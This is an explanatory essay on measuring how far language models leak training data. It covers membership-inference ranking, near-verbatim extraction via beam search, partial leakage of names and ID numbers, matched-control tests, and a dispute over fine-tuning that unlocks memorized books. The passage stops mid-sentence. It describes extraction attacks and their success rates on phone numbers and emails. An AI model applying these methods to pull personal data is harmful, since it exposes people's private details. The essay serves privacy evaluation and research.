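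Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether an attacker could choose better with membership inference, a family of methods for estimating whether a text was in a model's training data. They had GPT-Neo 1.3B generate up to 100 candidate suffixes for each of 1,000 prefixes from the extraction contest, scored the candidates with 11 methods, and checked whether the top one was exactly right. The simplest method ranks candidates by their probability under the model:

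| Candidates per prefix | Top-ranked candidate correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% |
| 5 | 49.7% |
| 20 | 50.8% |
| 100 | 51.1% |

A hundred tries raised the exact rate by only six percentage points over one try, and nearly half of the top picks were still wrong. The more elaborate methods hardly helped; the best reached 51.5%. One method, which compares a suffix with a lowercase version of itself, fell from 45.0% to 42.3% as the number of candidates grew.

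The rate for the top pick doesn't show why the gains stopped. The model may never have generated the true suffix, or it may have generated it and ranked something else higher. The sampling settings also favoured probable tokens, so many of the hundred candidates may have been duplicates. Still, an attacker who must choose one answer gains much less from extra samples than the formula for the probability of at least one success suggests.

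#### Deciding which answers to trust

An attacker can also discard answers that look doubtful. Al Sahili and colleagues took the top pick for each prefix and tested how well each method separated correct picks from incorrect ones. The model's probability achieved an AUROC of 0.83. The best method, which compares the suffix's probability with and without the prefix, achieved 0.88.

With a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong answers, the best method kept 41% of the right ones. For 1,000 prefixes, the attacker would keep about 208 correct suffixes and 25 wrong ones. Almost nine in ten of the remaining answers would be right, but the attacker would also have discarded about 300 correct suffixes.

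Al Sahili and colleagues warn that wrong answers could be more common in a real attack, because the contest's passages were fairly easy to extract.

They also tested phone numbers, which are closer to what an attacker might want. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on Enron emails and used greedy decoding to complete the numbers. Of the numbers that appeared only once in the training set, Llama reproduced 33.5% and Qwen 44.8%. Training made three passes over the data, so the models saw even these numbers three times. For numbers that appeared five times in the training set, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. The model's probability separated right numbers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.91 for both models, so an attacker who couldn't check the numbers by calling them would still have a good idea of which were right.

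## How much more extraction appears when near misses count?

Sampling a model many times recovers passages that greedy decoding misses, but an output with one misplaced comma still fails the exact test. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper and colleagues counted such near misses, accepting up to five wrong, extra or missing tokens in a 50-token suffix. The number of extractable passages rose by about a fifth in one test and more than doubled in another.

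That is a large correction for someone measuring how much of a book a model can reproduce. Its significance for privacy is harder to judge, because five edits could be five misplaced commas or could produce a different phone number.

### Two ways to count errors

The Hamming distance, which determines the fractional rate, is the number of positions where two texts of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other, where each edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. Here are the three faulty outputs from the earlier five-token example:

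| True suffix | Model's output | Hamming | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|
| extension 0142 in the afternoon | extension 0124 in the afternoon | 1 | 1 |
| the parcel goes to Leeds | the invoice goes to accounts | 2 | 2 |
| paid in full last March | now paid in full last | 5 | 2 |

In the last row every position is wrong, but deleting "now" and adding "March" corrects the output. For texts of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because replacing each wrong token is always one way to correct the output.

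An output is a near-verbatim match if its distance from the true suffix is within a chosen tolerance. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a version that divides the edit distance by the text's length. Five edits in 50 tokens is then a distance of 0.1.

A near-verbatim rate still counts each passage as either extracted or not, but with a looser threshold than the exact rate. The threshold limits the number of edits, regardless of how much the changed tokens matter. With a tolerance of one edit, the passage with the wrong telephone extension counts as extracted, while the one with the shifted sentence about the payment does not.

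### The probability of a near miss

The exact extraction probability covers a single output, the true suffix. The near-verbatim probability is the chance that one sampled output falls anywhere within the tolerance:

near-verbatim probability = sum of P(output | prefix) over all outputs within the tolerance

Cooper and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in Llama 1 13B's training data. Given one 50-token prefix, the model has a 14.3% chance of continuing with the exact text. Its greedy output differs slightly from the book and has a probability of 14.8%, and another near copy has 6.7%. When all the near misses they found are included, the chance of an exact or near copy is at least 71.6%, about five times the chance of an exact copy alone.

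The same sum is less informative about Marta Ellison's phone number. In the earlier example, the exact probability is 25%, and the model gives the wrong digits "0124" a slightly higher probability than the right ones. With a tolerance of one edit, the output with "0124" also counts and adds 32%, assuming the wrong digits don't affect the rest of the sentence. The near-verbatim probability is then at least 57%, but 32 percentage points of it come from output with the wrong number.

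#### Why nobody can add it up directly

One pass of the model is enough for the exact probability, but the number of near misses is enormous. Take a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and allow up to two replacements:

- no replacements: 1 output
- one replacement: 50 positions × 31,999 other tokens = 1,599,950 outputs
- two replacements: 1,225 pairs of positions × 31,999² = about 1.25 trillion outputs

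Insertions and deletions add more, and so does every further edit.

A tester could instead generate many outputs and count the share that fall within the tolerance. With enough samples, that share approaches the true probability. But estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 10% of its value takes around 100,000 samples per passage, and a test set has thousands of passages. Small samples are close to useless because their estimates are so imprecise. For one *Gatsby* passage with a near-verbatim probability of about 1%, the confidence interval after 30 samples ran from zero to over 10%.

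### Searching for the likely near misses

Almost all of those trillion outputs are nonsense that the model would never write, such as the true suffix with "jazz" in place of "the". Cooper and colleagues therefore look only for the probable ones, with a modified form of beam search:

1. Give the model the prefix and take its 40 most probable next tokens, with their probabilities rescaled as in top-k sampling.
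2. Keep the 20 most probable of these one-token beginnings.
3. Extend each of the 20 by its own 40 most probable next tokens. This makes 800 candidates, and the probability of each is the product of its token probabilities.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and extend them again, until they are 50 tokens long. After the last token, keep all 800.
5. Throw out every output that is more than five edits from the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

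A smaller search shows why the result is a lower bound. Suppose that the true ending is "calls before noon", that the search considers two next tokens at a time, and that it keeps two candidates:

| Step | Candidates and probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | calls 0.80, messages 0.20 | both |
| 2 | calls before 0.72, messages before 0.14, calls after 0.08, messages after 0.06 | the first two |
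| 3 | calls before noon 0.54, calls before lunch 0.18, messages before noon 0.07, messages before lunch 0.07 | all four |

With a tolerance of one edit, the first three outputs in the last row count, and their probabilities total 0.79. The true near-verbatim probability is a little higher, because the search missed "calls after noon", which is also within one edit, when it dropped "calls after" at the second step. The search can miss outputs, but it can't overcount, because it computes each output's probability exactly and includes it only once.

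A lower bound of zero would be valid, so the method is only useful if it misses little. For a 50-token output to have a probability of 0.001 or more, its tokens need a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.87. At most nine of them can have a probability of 0.5 or less, and the rest must each be the model's most likely token. An output like that stays near the top of the list at every step. If its probability so far is always above 1 in 21, the search can't drop it, because that would require 20 higher-ranked candidates, and the total probability would exceed 1.

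The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage. For the *Gatsby* passage with a probability of about 1%, it found 89% of the probability that the researchers estimated from a very large number of samples. They also tried a version that drops a partial output as soon as it can no longer finish within the tolerance, which leaves room for better candidates and usually finds more. Both versions use the true suffix to decide which outputs count, so an attacker who doesn't already have the text can't use them.

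### Results for Wikipedia, a novel and emails

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a match in one sample. These are the results for the largest model they tested on each text:

| Model and text | Greedy, exact | Probabilistic, exact | Probabilistic, up to five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.42% | 2.57% |
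| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.30% | 32.3% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.10% | 7.80% |

The two probabilistic columns come from the search, which also misses some exact copies. Direct computation gives exact rates of 1.61% for Wikipedia, 20.91% for *Gatsby* and 6.52% for the emails. Compared with these rates, counting near misses increases the number of extracted passages by at least 60% for Wikipedia, 54% for *Gatsby* and 20% for the emails.

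The figures in the greedy column are for one query per passage, but a passage that barely reaches the 1 in 1,000 threshold would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of success.

Near misses also matter to an attacker with one query. On the 10,000 Wikipedia articles, accepting up to five edits raised the greedy rate from 0.61% to 1.62%. That is almost the same as the directly computed exact rate for an attacker who samples thousands of times, though the two methods needn't find the same passages. On Wikipedia pages created after the model's training data was collected, the rates stayed close to zero, and the few hits were stock text that older pages also contain. (In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue that near-duplicates of training text should count as training text when testers choose such comparisons.)

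In *Gatsby*, 1,606 passages were extractable from Llama 2 70B only when near misses counted, and 1,289 of them had a verbatim probability of zero. Their average near-verbatim probability was 8.6%, and the highest was 86.3%. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 such passages.

The researchers started a new passage every 20 characters, so neighbouring passages among the 1,606 overlap heavily. A 50-token suffix covers roughly 200 characters, so a single misprint can appear in about ten suffixes.

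#### The Enron emails

Of the three texts, the emails are the closest to private data, and counting near misses added the least for them. Repeated attempts made more difference, raising the exact-match rate for Pythia 12B from 3.84% to 6.52%. Also accepting up to five edits raised the rate only to 7.80%.

Larger models also reproduced the emails more precisely. Of the emails extractable from the smallest Pythia model in the study, 45% counted only because of near misses, compared with 22% for the largest. For the typical extractable email, the exact text accounted for 5% of the smallest model's near-verbatim probability and 62% of the largest model's.

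Counting near misses made a much larger difference for some emails than the average suggests. Their probability of exact extraction was between 1% and 10%, but their probability of near-verbatim extraction was above 10%, often several times as high. An increase from 1% to 10% cuts the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of success from 299 to 29.

These rates are still a poor measure of how easily phone numbers or addresses can be extracted. The test used the first 100 tokens of each email, so it would miss a phone number in the signature of a longer email. The Enron collection also contains many duplicates, which the Pile's creators didn't remove, and models memorize repeated text more readily.

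#### What the edits changed

In the novels, the edits were mostly trivial. The researchers' copy of the *Gatsby* passage with the 86.3% near-verbatim probability had the misprint "whe Daisy", where the model wrote "when Daisy". In another passage, the only difference was a space next to a dash. A passage from *Winnie the Pooh* failed the exact test because the model wrote "honeycomb" without a hyphen. The model still reproduced these passages in substance, and the researchers suggest that it may have seen several editions of the books.

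The exact probability was zero and the near-verbatim probability was 86% because the model had memorized the sentence but would never have produced its misprint. A company that tests its model on badly formatted customer records could also get an exact probability of zero and wrongly conclude that the records are safe.

The two Wikipedia near misses that Cooper and colleagues print are less uniform. In one, the model put a full stop on the other side of a quotation mark. In the other, it changed the "Executive Committee" of a film award to the "Award Committee", a harmless factual error. Cooper and colleagues don't report which tokens were wrong in the emails. The extra emails may differ from the originals by a few line breaks, or they may have the wrong names and dates, and these two possibilities have opposite implications for privacy.

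### Four-token names

Personal details are usually much shorter than 50 tokens, and the result looks quite different for short strings. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) tested names of people, organisations and places that were exactly four tokens long. It took 10,000 names from web pages in Llama's training data and another 10,000 from the Pile, which Meta had used to train its OPT model. Each model was given the 50 tokens before a name, and the paper computed the chance that it would produce the name exactly and the chance that it would get one or two of the four tokens wrong.

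Under top-k sampling with a small k, only about 5% to 7% of the names were more likely to come out with one wrong token than with none, and 12% to 15% were more likely to come out with two wrong tokens than with none.

Tiwari and Suh's explanation is that after a wrong token, the model has to produce the rest of the name from a faulty beginning, which is usually harder than continuing from a correct one. A wrong last token doesn't cause this problem because nothing comes after it. In each dataset, they looked at the 100 most probable near misses with one wrong token. The last token was the wrong one in 60 of the names from web pages and 71 of those from the Pile.

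Their examples include harmless errors and serious ones:

| Name in the training data | Probability | More probable output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gimpo Airport | 3.2% | Gimpo International | 92% |
| Egglestone Abbey | 0 | Egglestone is | 40% |
| Mariano Rahoy | 0 | Mariano Rajoy | 97% |

"Gimpo International" is probably just the start of "Gimpo International Airport". "Rahoy" is a misspelling of a former Spanish prime minister's name, which the model corrected, much as Llama corrected the misprint in *Gatsby*. "Egglestone is" omits that the place is an abbey. In a fourth example, the model kept a person's surname but changed the first name from Karl to Stephen. An attacker who trusted this output would have the wrong person, but a measure that allows one wrong token would count it as a success.

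### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Cooper and colleagues found much more extraction when they counted near misses, while Tiwari and Suh concluded that partial leakage isn't easier than exact leakage. Most of the conflict comes from the definitions. Cooper and colleagues count outputs with *up to* five edits, which includes the exact text, so their near-verbatim probability can never be lower than the exact one. Tiwari and Suh count outputs with *exactly* one or two errors and compare their probability with that of the exact text. Suppose a model produces a name correctly 40% of the time and with one wrong token 30% of the time. Cooper and colleagues' method would add the two to get 70%, while Tiwari and Suh's would compare 30% with 40% and find that the name is not easier to extract with an error.

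Counting near misses can also raise the extraction rate much more for a long text than for a short one, even when the model is equally accurate on both. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time, with errors that don't affect later tokens, would produce a four-token name without error 81% of the time and with exactly one error 17% of the time. It would produce a 50-token passage without error only 8% of the time, with exactly one error 20% of the time, and with at most five errors 96% of the time. These tolerances aren't equivalent, since one error is a quarter of the name and five errors are a tenth of the passage.

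Real errors affect later tokens more in some types of text than in others. A model usually continues a novel the same way after omitting a comma, but if it gets one fragment of a name wrong, where the name is split into pieces such as "G", "im" and "po", it rarely gets the rest right.

The last difference is the decoding method. Tiwari and Suh repeated the one-error test with four methods, including top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set total probability. The table shows the share of names that were more likely to come out with exactly one wrong token than with none:

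| Decoding method | Llama, web pages | OPT, the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary sampling from the whole vocabulary | at least 36.2% | at least 51.9% |

(The top-k figures are higher than the 5% to 7% above, and the paper is inconsistent about whether k was 5 or 10.)

Under ordinary sampling, about half the names from the Pile were easier to extract with an error than exactly, which almost reverses the main finding. Top-k sampling with a small k gives most faulty versions of a name a probability of zero. Ordinary sampling gives every version some probability, and thousands of tiny probabilities can add up to more than the probability of the exact name. Cooper and colleagues used k = 40, which allows more near misses than k = 5 or 10 but far fewer than sampling from the whole vocabulary.

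I don't think the reversal is very worrying. When a high total comes from thousands of unlikely names, an attacker would see a different wrong name almost every time, with no sign of which token to correct. A single near miss that recurs, like the *Gatsby* sentence with the corrected misprint, would be much more useful to them. Tiwari and Suh suggest comparing meanings instead of tokens for data of this kind.

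### Counting corrections

The error counts that Chen and Shokri made for Pythia-6.9B, with each token predicted after the true text, are an example of what they call k/n-correction. Here n is the length of the suffix and k is the number of tokens that someone would have to correct along the way. (This k has nothing to do with top-k sampling.)

In one invented example, Alice's identity number is 123 456 789. Given only "Alice's ID is", the model writes 000 000 000, which is wrong in every digit. If someone supplies the first digit, the model continues correctly through the 6, and if someone then supplies the 7, it finishes with 89. The number of digits that must be supplied, k, is therefore only two, although the Hamming distance of nine makes the identity number look safe.

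Such a number is much less safe than the row of zeros suggests. An attacker who knew that it needed two corrections, but not which ones, would have 2,916 candidates to try, as many as for a Social Security number with two wrong digits. The usual exact-match test would score this number the same as one the model had never seen.

#### The 90% figure

Chen and Shokri report that 89.5% of the training passages they tested on Pythia-6.9B were "partially memorized". This category includes every passage where the model made at least one error in the ten-token suffix, even if it got nine tokens wrong. They didn't run the same count on text from outside the training data, so some of the correct tokens may be guesses.

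The roughly 19% of suffixes with only one or two errors are better candidates for partial memorization. Error counts also depend heavily on the type of text. The model needed no corrections for 44.2% of the suffixes from GitHub, which are mostly computer code, but for only 1.3% of those from medical papers. Without GitHub, the average share that needed no corrections falls from 10.5% to 4.9%. Code and mathematics exercises needed about three corrections per suffix, and the other texts about five. This difference could be due to memorization or to the stricter patterns that code and exercises follow.

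#### How many of these passages can an attacker complete?

So far, attacks can correct few near misses without knowing the true text. Chen and Shokri built one such attack, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a much smaller model. It favours tokens that are unusually likely under the larger model, since that model may have seen them in training.

Across five sizes of Pythia, the attack completed on average 5% to 9% of the suffixes that needed one correction and under 1% of those that needed two. The success rate for one correction hardly changed when the suffix length increased from ten tokens to 50. Taking ten samples or using ordinary beam search did no better.

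The attack also fails on some passages that greedy decoding would have completed. It can't detect which tokens need correcting, so it sometimes replaces a correct one, and it lost between 12% and 16% of the suffixes that needed no corrections. In Chen and Shokri's totals for Pythia-6.9B, the attack extracted 4.8% of all suffixes on the mathematics exercises, the same as greedy decoding, and 43.7% on GitHub, slightly less than greedy decoding's 44.2%.

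The attack extracts different passages than the other method does, but not more of them. Someone who ran both would extract about 6.0% of the mathematics suffixes and 46.3% of the GitHub ones, but would have two candidate suffixes for many prefixes and need a way to choose between them.

Chen and Shokri used text with no sensitive personal data and didn't sort the errors by type, so the identity number remains an illustration. They suggest that a more common or generic token often narrowly outranks the right one. This is still a reason for caution, because the tokens most likely to be outranked in a personal record would be the unusual ones, such as a rare surname or the digits of a phone number.

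## How much matching would occur without memorization?

A language model can match text that was not in its training data. It will complete "Please do not hesitate to" with "contact me" whether or not it was trained on that particular email. Matches can be much longer when the text is a template. A model trained on thousands of copies of a software licence can complete the licence at the top of a brand-new file, although it has no information about the file or its author. Accidental matches are more common when the suffix is short or the tester accepts near misses and paraphrases.

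A model can also copy its answer from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat Wikipedia passages supplied in the prompt. It exactly reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries created after its training ended. A tester who used only the training passages could mistake this copying for memorization and report an extraction rate of 70%.

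A published method has the same weakness as that test. It searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a model produce a chosen text, and counts a success if the string is shorter than the text. Using a slightly relaxed version, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark was one token shorter than the remark and contained several of its words.

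### Matched controls

To find out how many matches are accidental, a tester can run the same test on matched controls. Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose the training passages to test.
2. Choose controls in the same way, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length, but from outside the training data.
3. Score every passage by the same procedure, for example by its extraction probability.
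4. Choose a false-positive rate, the share of unseen passages that the test may wrongly label as memorized.
5. Use the control scores to set a threshold for that rate, and count a training passage as memorized only if it scores above the threshold.

With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If a tested passage were really unseen, it would be just another draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 5,001 scores. Its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%. Statisticians call this a conformal test. It works whatever the distribution of the scores, and the tester can also express it as a p-value:

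p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

The passage counts as memorized if p is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate. With 5,000 controls, p can't fall below 1 in 5,001, so a tester who wants a rate under 0.02% needs more controls.

The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so if someone tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1%, about five will pass. The 0.1% rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. For any one set of 5,000 controls, the true rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.15%.

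To correct an extraction rate for accidental matches, subtract the false-positive rate:

corrected rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate

#### Ten tokens and fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied this to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix. These are the results with greedy decoding, with the subtraction in the last column:

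| Suffix length | Training passages matched | False-positive floor | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can support when each match is scored as a yes or a no. For ten-token suffixes, it is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For 50-token suffixes, it comes from a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

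The ten-token rate in the table is eight times the 50-token rate, but the two tests have very different false-positive rates, so these figures don't fairly compare memorization. Extraction probabilities allow a fairer comparison because the tester can set the same false-positive rate for both lengths. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needs an extraction probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needs only about 1 in 112,000. The corrected rates are 1.06% for ten tokens and 2.64% for fifty. The longer suffixes reveal more memorization because an unseen 50-token passage almost never gets even a modest probability.

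Subtracting the number of matches expected without memorization corrects the total but doesn't identify which matches are accidental. In the ten-token test, 377 of the 5,000 training passages matched, and about 92 of those matches would be expected based on the controls. The corrected rate is therefore little help to someone who wants to know whether the model memorized their own data.

#### Imperfect controls

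If some controls contain training text, they score too high and raise the threshold, so the tester misses real memorization. If the controls are less predictable than the passages under test, the threshold is too low and ordinary phrases look memorized. Using passages from new novels as controls for office emails would probably cause this second error, because emails contain stock phrases, such as "please find attached", that novels rarely use.

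For a single book, there is no population of passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a novel Dan Brown published in 2025. After removing quotations from older works, they set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave any passage of the newer book. They did the same for three other pairs, including one whose control, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". This method shows how high comparable unseen prose scored, but it doesn't provide a false-positive rate.

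For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but only one passage of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*.

A probability of 10⁻²¹ can therefore be evidence of memorization, although nobody could ever sample that passage from the model. Cooper and colleagues respond with a two-part definition. A passage is extractably memorized if:

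1. its score clears the threshold set by a matched comparison; and
2. a fixed procedure will produce it with near certainty, such as a 95% chance, within a realistic query budget.

With a budget of 100,000 queries, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions, or 18.7% if near-verbatim matches count.

### When deleted text still comes out

It can be hard to tell what text a model has never seen. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They then prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether they produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these passages. For each of several model sizes, the researchers deleted the completed passages from the training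 data, trained a new model on the rest and repeated the test. The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages.

Near-copies explain much of this. When the researchers searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving passages, they found a slightly different version of each one. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target. The new model completed only about 1% of the passages, and these tended to be simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with a small OLMo model. Many of the passages that this model had completed before the deletion were licences and other boilerplate.

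Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also taught models to write a text without ever showing it to them intact. They trained the models on up to 2,000 copies of a recent text, each with about half of its tokens replaced by random ones. Because the replaced tokens were in different places in each copy, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write the original.

They conclude that shared runs of tokens are a poor way to define what is in a training set. Cooper and colleagues object to a stronger conclusion they see in this work, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They count near-copies as training data, so if a model completes a deleted passage after training on a near-copy, they would say that the model memorized the near-copy and that the test was contaminated.

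The two groups hardly disagree about what happened. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues themselves describe the surviving passages as either training data under a broader definition or text too simple to prove anything. For privacy, the broader definition is more useful. Suppose a company deletes an email containing Marta Ellison's phone number from its training data but keeps a colleague's reply that quotes the email with different line breaks. Her number is still in the training data, and a filter for exact copies of the email won't find the quoted version.

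### Short secrets and predictable text

The usual 50-token minimum is a rule of thumb for ordinary prose. A match is convincing evidence of memorization if it would be very unlikely otherwise, and length is only a rough guide to how unlikely it would be.

A card number is short, perhaps six tokens, but hard to guess. Even if the first eight digits are known from the bank's name and the check digit is computed from the rest, seven random digits remain, so a blind guess has a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. A tester who took 100 samples for each of 1,000 customers would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any match by chance. If a model gives the right number for a named customer, it has almost certainly memorized it, even though the match is shorter than the ten-token suffixes that had a false-positive floor of 1.84%.

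This assumes that the number doesn't appear in the prompt, for instance in a quoted earlier email, and that the tester checks it against the right person. Suppose a bank has issued a million of the 10 million valid numbers that start with its eight-digit prefix. One in ten valid guesses would then match somebody's card, so a working card number with no name attached is weak evidence of memorization.

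Names are much easier to guess. Suppose the private detail is the first name of Ellison's husband, and one man in 50 of his generation has the most common name. A model that always guesses that name will be right 2% of the time, producing about 20 "extractions" in a test of 1,000 people.

Email addresses can be long and still predictable. Ellison's work address may take ten tokens, but anyone who knows her name, her employer and the employer's usual format can work it out. *Leak It* discards an identifier if the model also produces it after an unrelated prompt. That check would miss this case, because an unrelated prompt wouldn't contain her name.

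When a secret is chosen at random, every other value it could have had is a matched control, so testers don't need to find controls separately. The exposure measure of Carlini and colleagues already uses these controls by ranking the true value among all possible values. Dividing that rank by the number of possible values gives the p-value of the conformal test, so a random code that the model ranks first out of 1,024 has a p-value of 1/1,024.

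### Five-word matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A measure that gives partial credit can reach a high score through accidental matches alone, especially if it pools them over many outputs. Researchers argued about such a score in 2026 in a dispute about copyright, but a privacy test that gives partial credit can have the same problem.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages in an author's style. They gave the models summaries of passages from other books and generated 100 outputs for each summary. Their coverage score is the share of a book's words in runs of five or more words that also appear in at least one output. To avoid counting text copied from the prompt, they first removed any five-word run also found in the summary.

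Without the extra training, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage. After extra training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the three models averaged 48.54% on books by 32 other authors. Coverage exceeded 85% for some books, and the longest single match was more than 460 words. Extra training on machine-written stories had much less effect. The researchers conclude that the models' weights already stored the books and that the extra training made them accessible.

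#### Cooper's critique

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction but calls the coverage score invalid. He wrote the critique after people involved in current or possible copyright lawsuits told him they wanted to cite the paper as evidence. He is also the first author of *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*.

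His first objection is that five words are far too few. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A five-word phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from a memorized book or from ordinary English. The procedure also generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which creates many opportunities for accidental matches, and a phrase that matches once is counted everywhere it occurs in the book.

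He also argues that the summaries reveal too much. They are about half as long as the original passages and describe events in the same order. In his invented example, a summary says that "a hobbit named Frodo, together with his companion Sam" decided to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book. The summary shares no five-word run with that sentence, so nothing is removed, but a model could easily write that sentence from the summary without having been trained on the book.

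The researchers didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have been the obvious check. Their experiment with machine-written stories changed the extra training but not whether the models had already seen the test book. In that experiment, GPT-4o still had a coverage of 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper points out that the paper can't treat such a figure as close to zero in a control and as a fifth of a book elsewhere.

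He notes that a weaker alternative is to keep the text and change the model. The comparison with GPT-2 was a control of this kind. GPT-2 got 16.6% of tokens right on passages from the Pile without having trained on it.

He estimates that generating the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. Anyone repeating the attack would also need the book to write the summaries and find the matching fragments in the output.

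#### The revised paper

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't mention Cooper's critique but includes new analyses that bear on it. One breaks down the covered words by the length of the match:

| Extra training on | Average coverage | Covered words in matches of 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same author's other books | 35.24% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
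| Murakami's novels | 48.54% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

This largely confirms Cooper's suspicion about the averages. The 37-word minimum falls inside the 20–49 group, so matches that meet it contain at most 11.7% of the covered words in the Murakami experiment and 3.5% in the other. Some of the shorter matches may be fragments of memorized passages, but the score doesn't distinguish them from matches that occur by chance.

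Individual books can differ greatly. GPT-4o's matches of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of *Coraline*, which is strong evidence that the model memorized much of the book.

The revised paper also estimates how much coverage occurs by chance. The researchers compared each of 30 books with outputs that the models had written from summaries of unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.10%. That is nearly a third of the 35.24% average for the same 30 books. The 11.10% figure probably underestimates false positives, because it excludes the Frodo problem, which arises only when the summary describes the book being tested.

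A third analysis found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with the original passage and how long a match the model produced. The summaries are therefore unlikely to explain the long matches, though Cooper never claimed they did. The researchers used only the longest match for each passage, so the result provides little evidence about the short matches that make up most of the coverage.

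The same score would be even less informative for office emails, where "please let me know if" would count as five extracted words every time it appeared.

### A guessed address and a memorized one

The baseline arguably doesn't matter for privacy, since a correct home address can do harm however the model arrived at it. Cooper and colleagues call a passage memorized only if its probability is above the baseline, whereas Liu, Evans and Xiong, who proposed (l, b)-inextractability, measure extraction risk by the absolute chance that the model outputs the text.

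They contrast this with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model. Suppose that someone could guess a record with probability p₀ without the model. If ε is the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stricter, then in the simplest version of the guarantee:

chance of reconstructing the record from the model ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

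With ε = 1, training can raise the chance of guessing a card number from 1 in 10 million to at most about 1 in 3.7 million. But it can raise the chance of guessing a more predictable detail from 30% to as much as 54%. The guarantee limits how much training adds to the chance of a correct guess, so it gives little protection to details that were already easy to guess.

Liu, Evans and Xiong give two reasons for preferring the absolute chance. The first is that a famous copyrighted book isn't permissible to reproduce just because it is easy to predict. The second is that nobody can accurately estimate the baseline for ordinary language. They also compared GPT-2 before and after extra training on Enron emails. Some fragments were likely to be generated even though the extra training had raised their probability only a little, and others were still very unlikely even after a large increase.

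Two invented cases show where the approaches differ. In one, the prompt says that Marta Ellison lives in one of the four flats at 12 Mill Lane, and the model writes "Flat 3", which happens to be right. In the other, the prompt contains only her name, and the model writes her full address because it memorized an email. Suppose each answer has a probability of 25%. The two risks are identical by the absolute measure, since an attacker needs four queries on average in either case, but only the second case is evidence of memorization by the matched comparison.

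The absolute measure is misleading for the flat, because an attacker could do just as well by picking a number from one to four, and deleting every email about Ellison from the training data wouldn't change the result. The two approaches largely agree on the memorized address. The second part of Cooper and colleagues' definition also requires a high enough absolute probability, so a memorized address with a probability of 10⁻²¹ isn't extractable under either approach.

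The matched comparison can also miss a real harm. Suppose that the prompt describes the view from Ellison's window and the bus she takes to work, and that the model works out her address from these clues:
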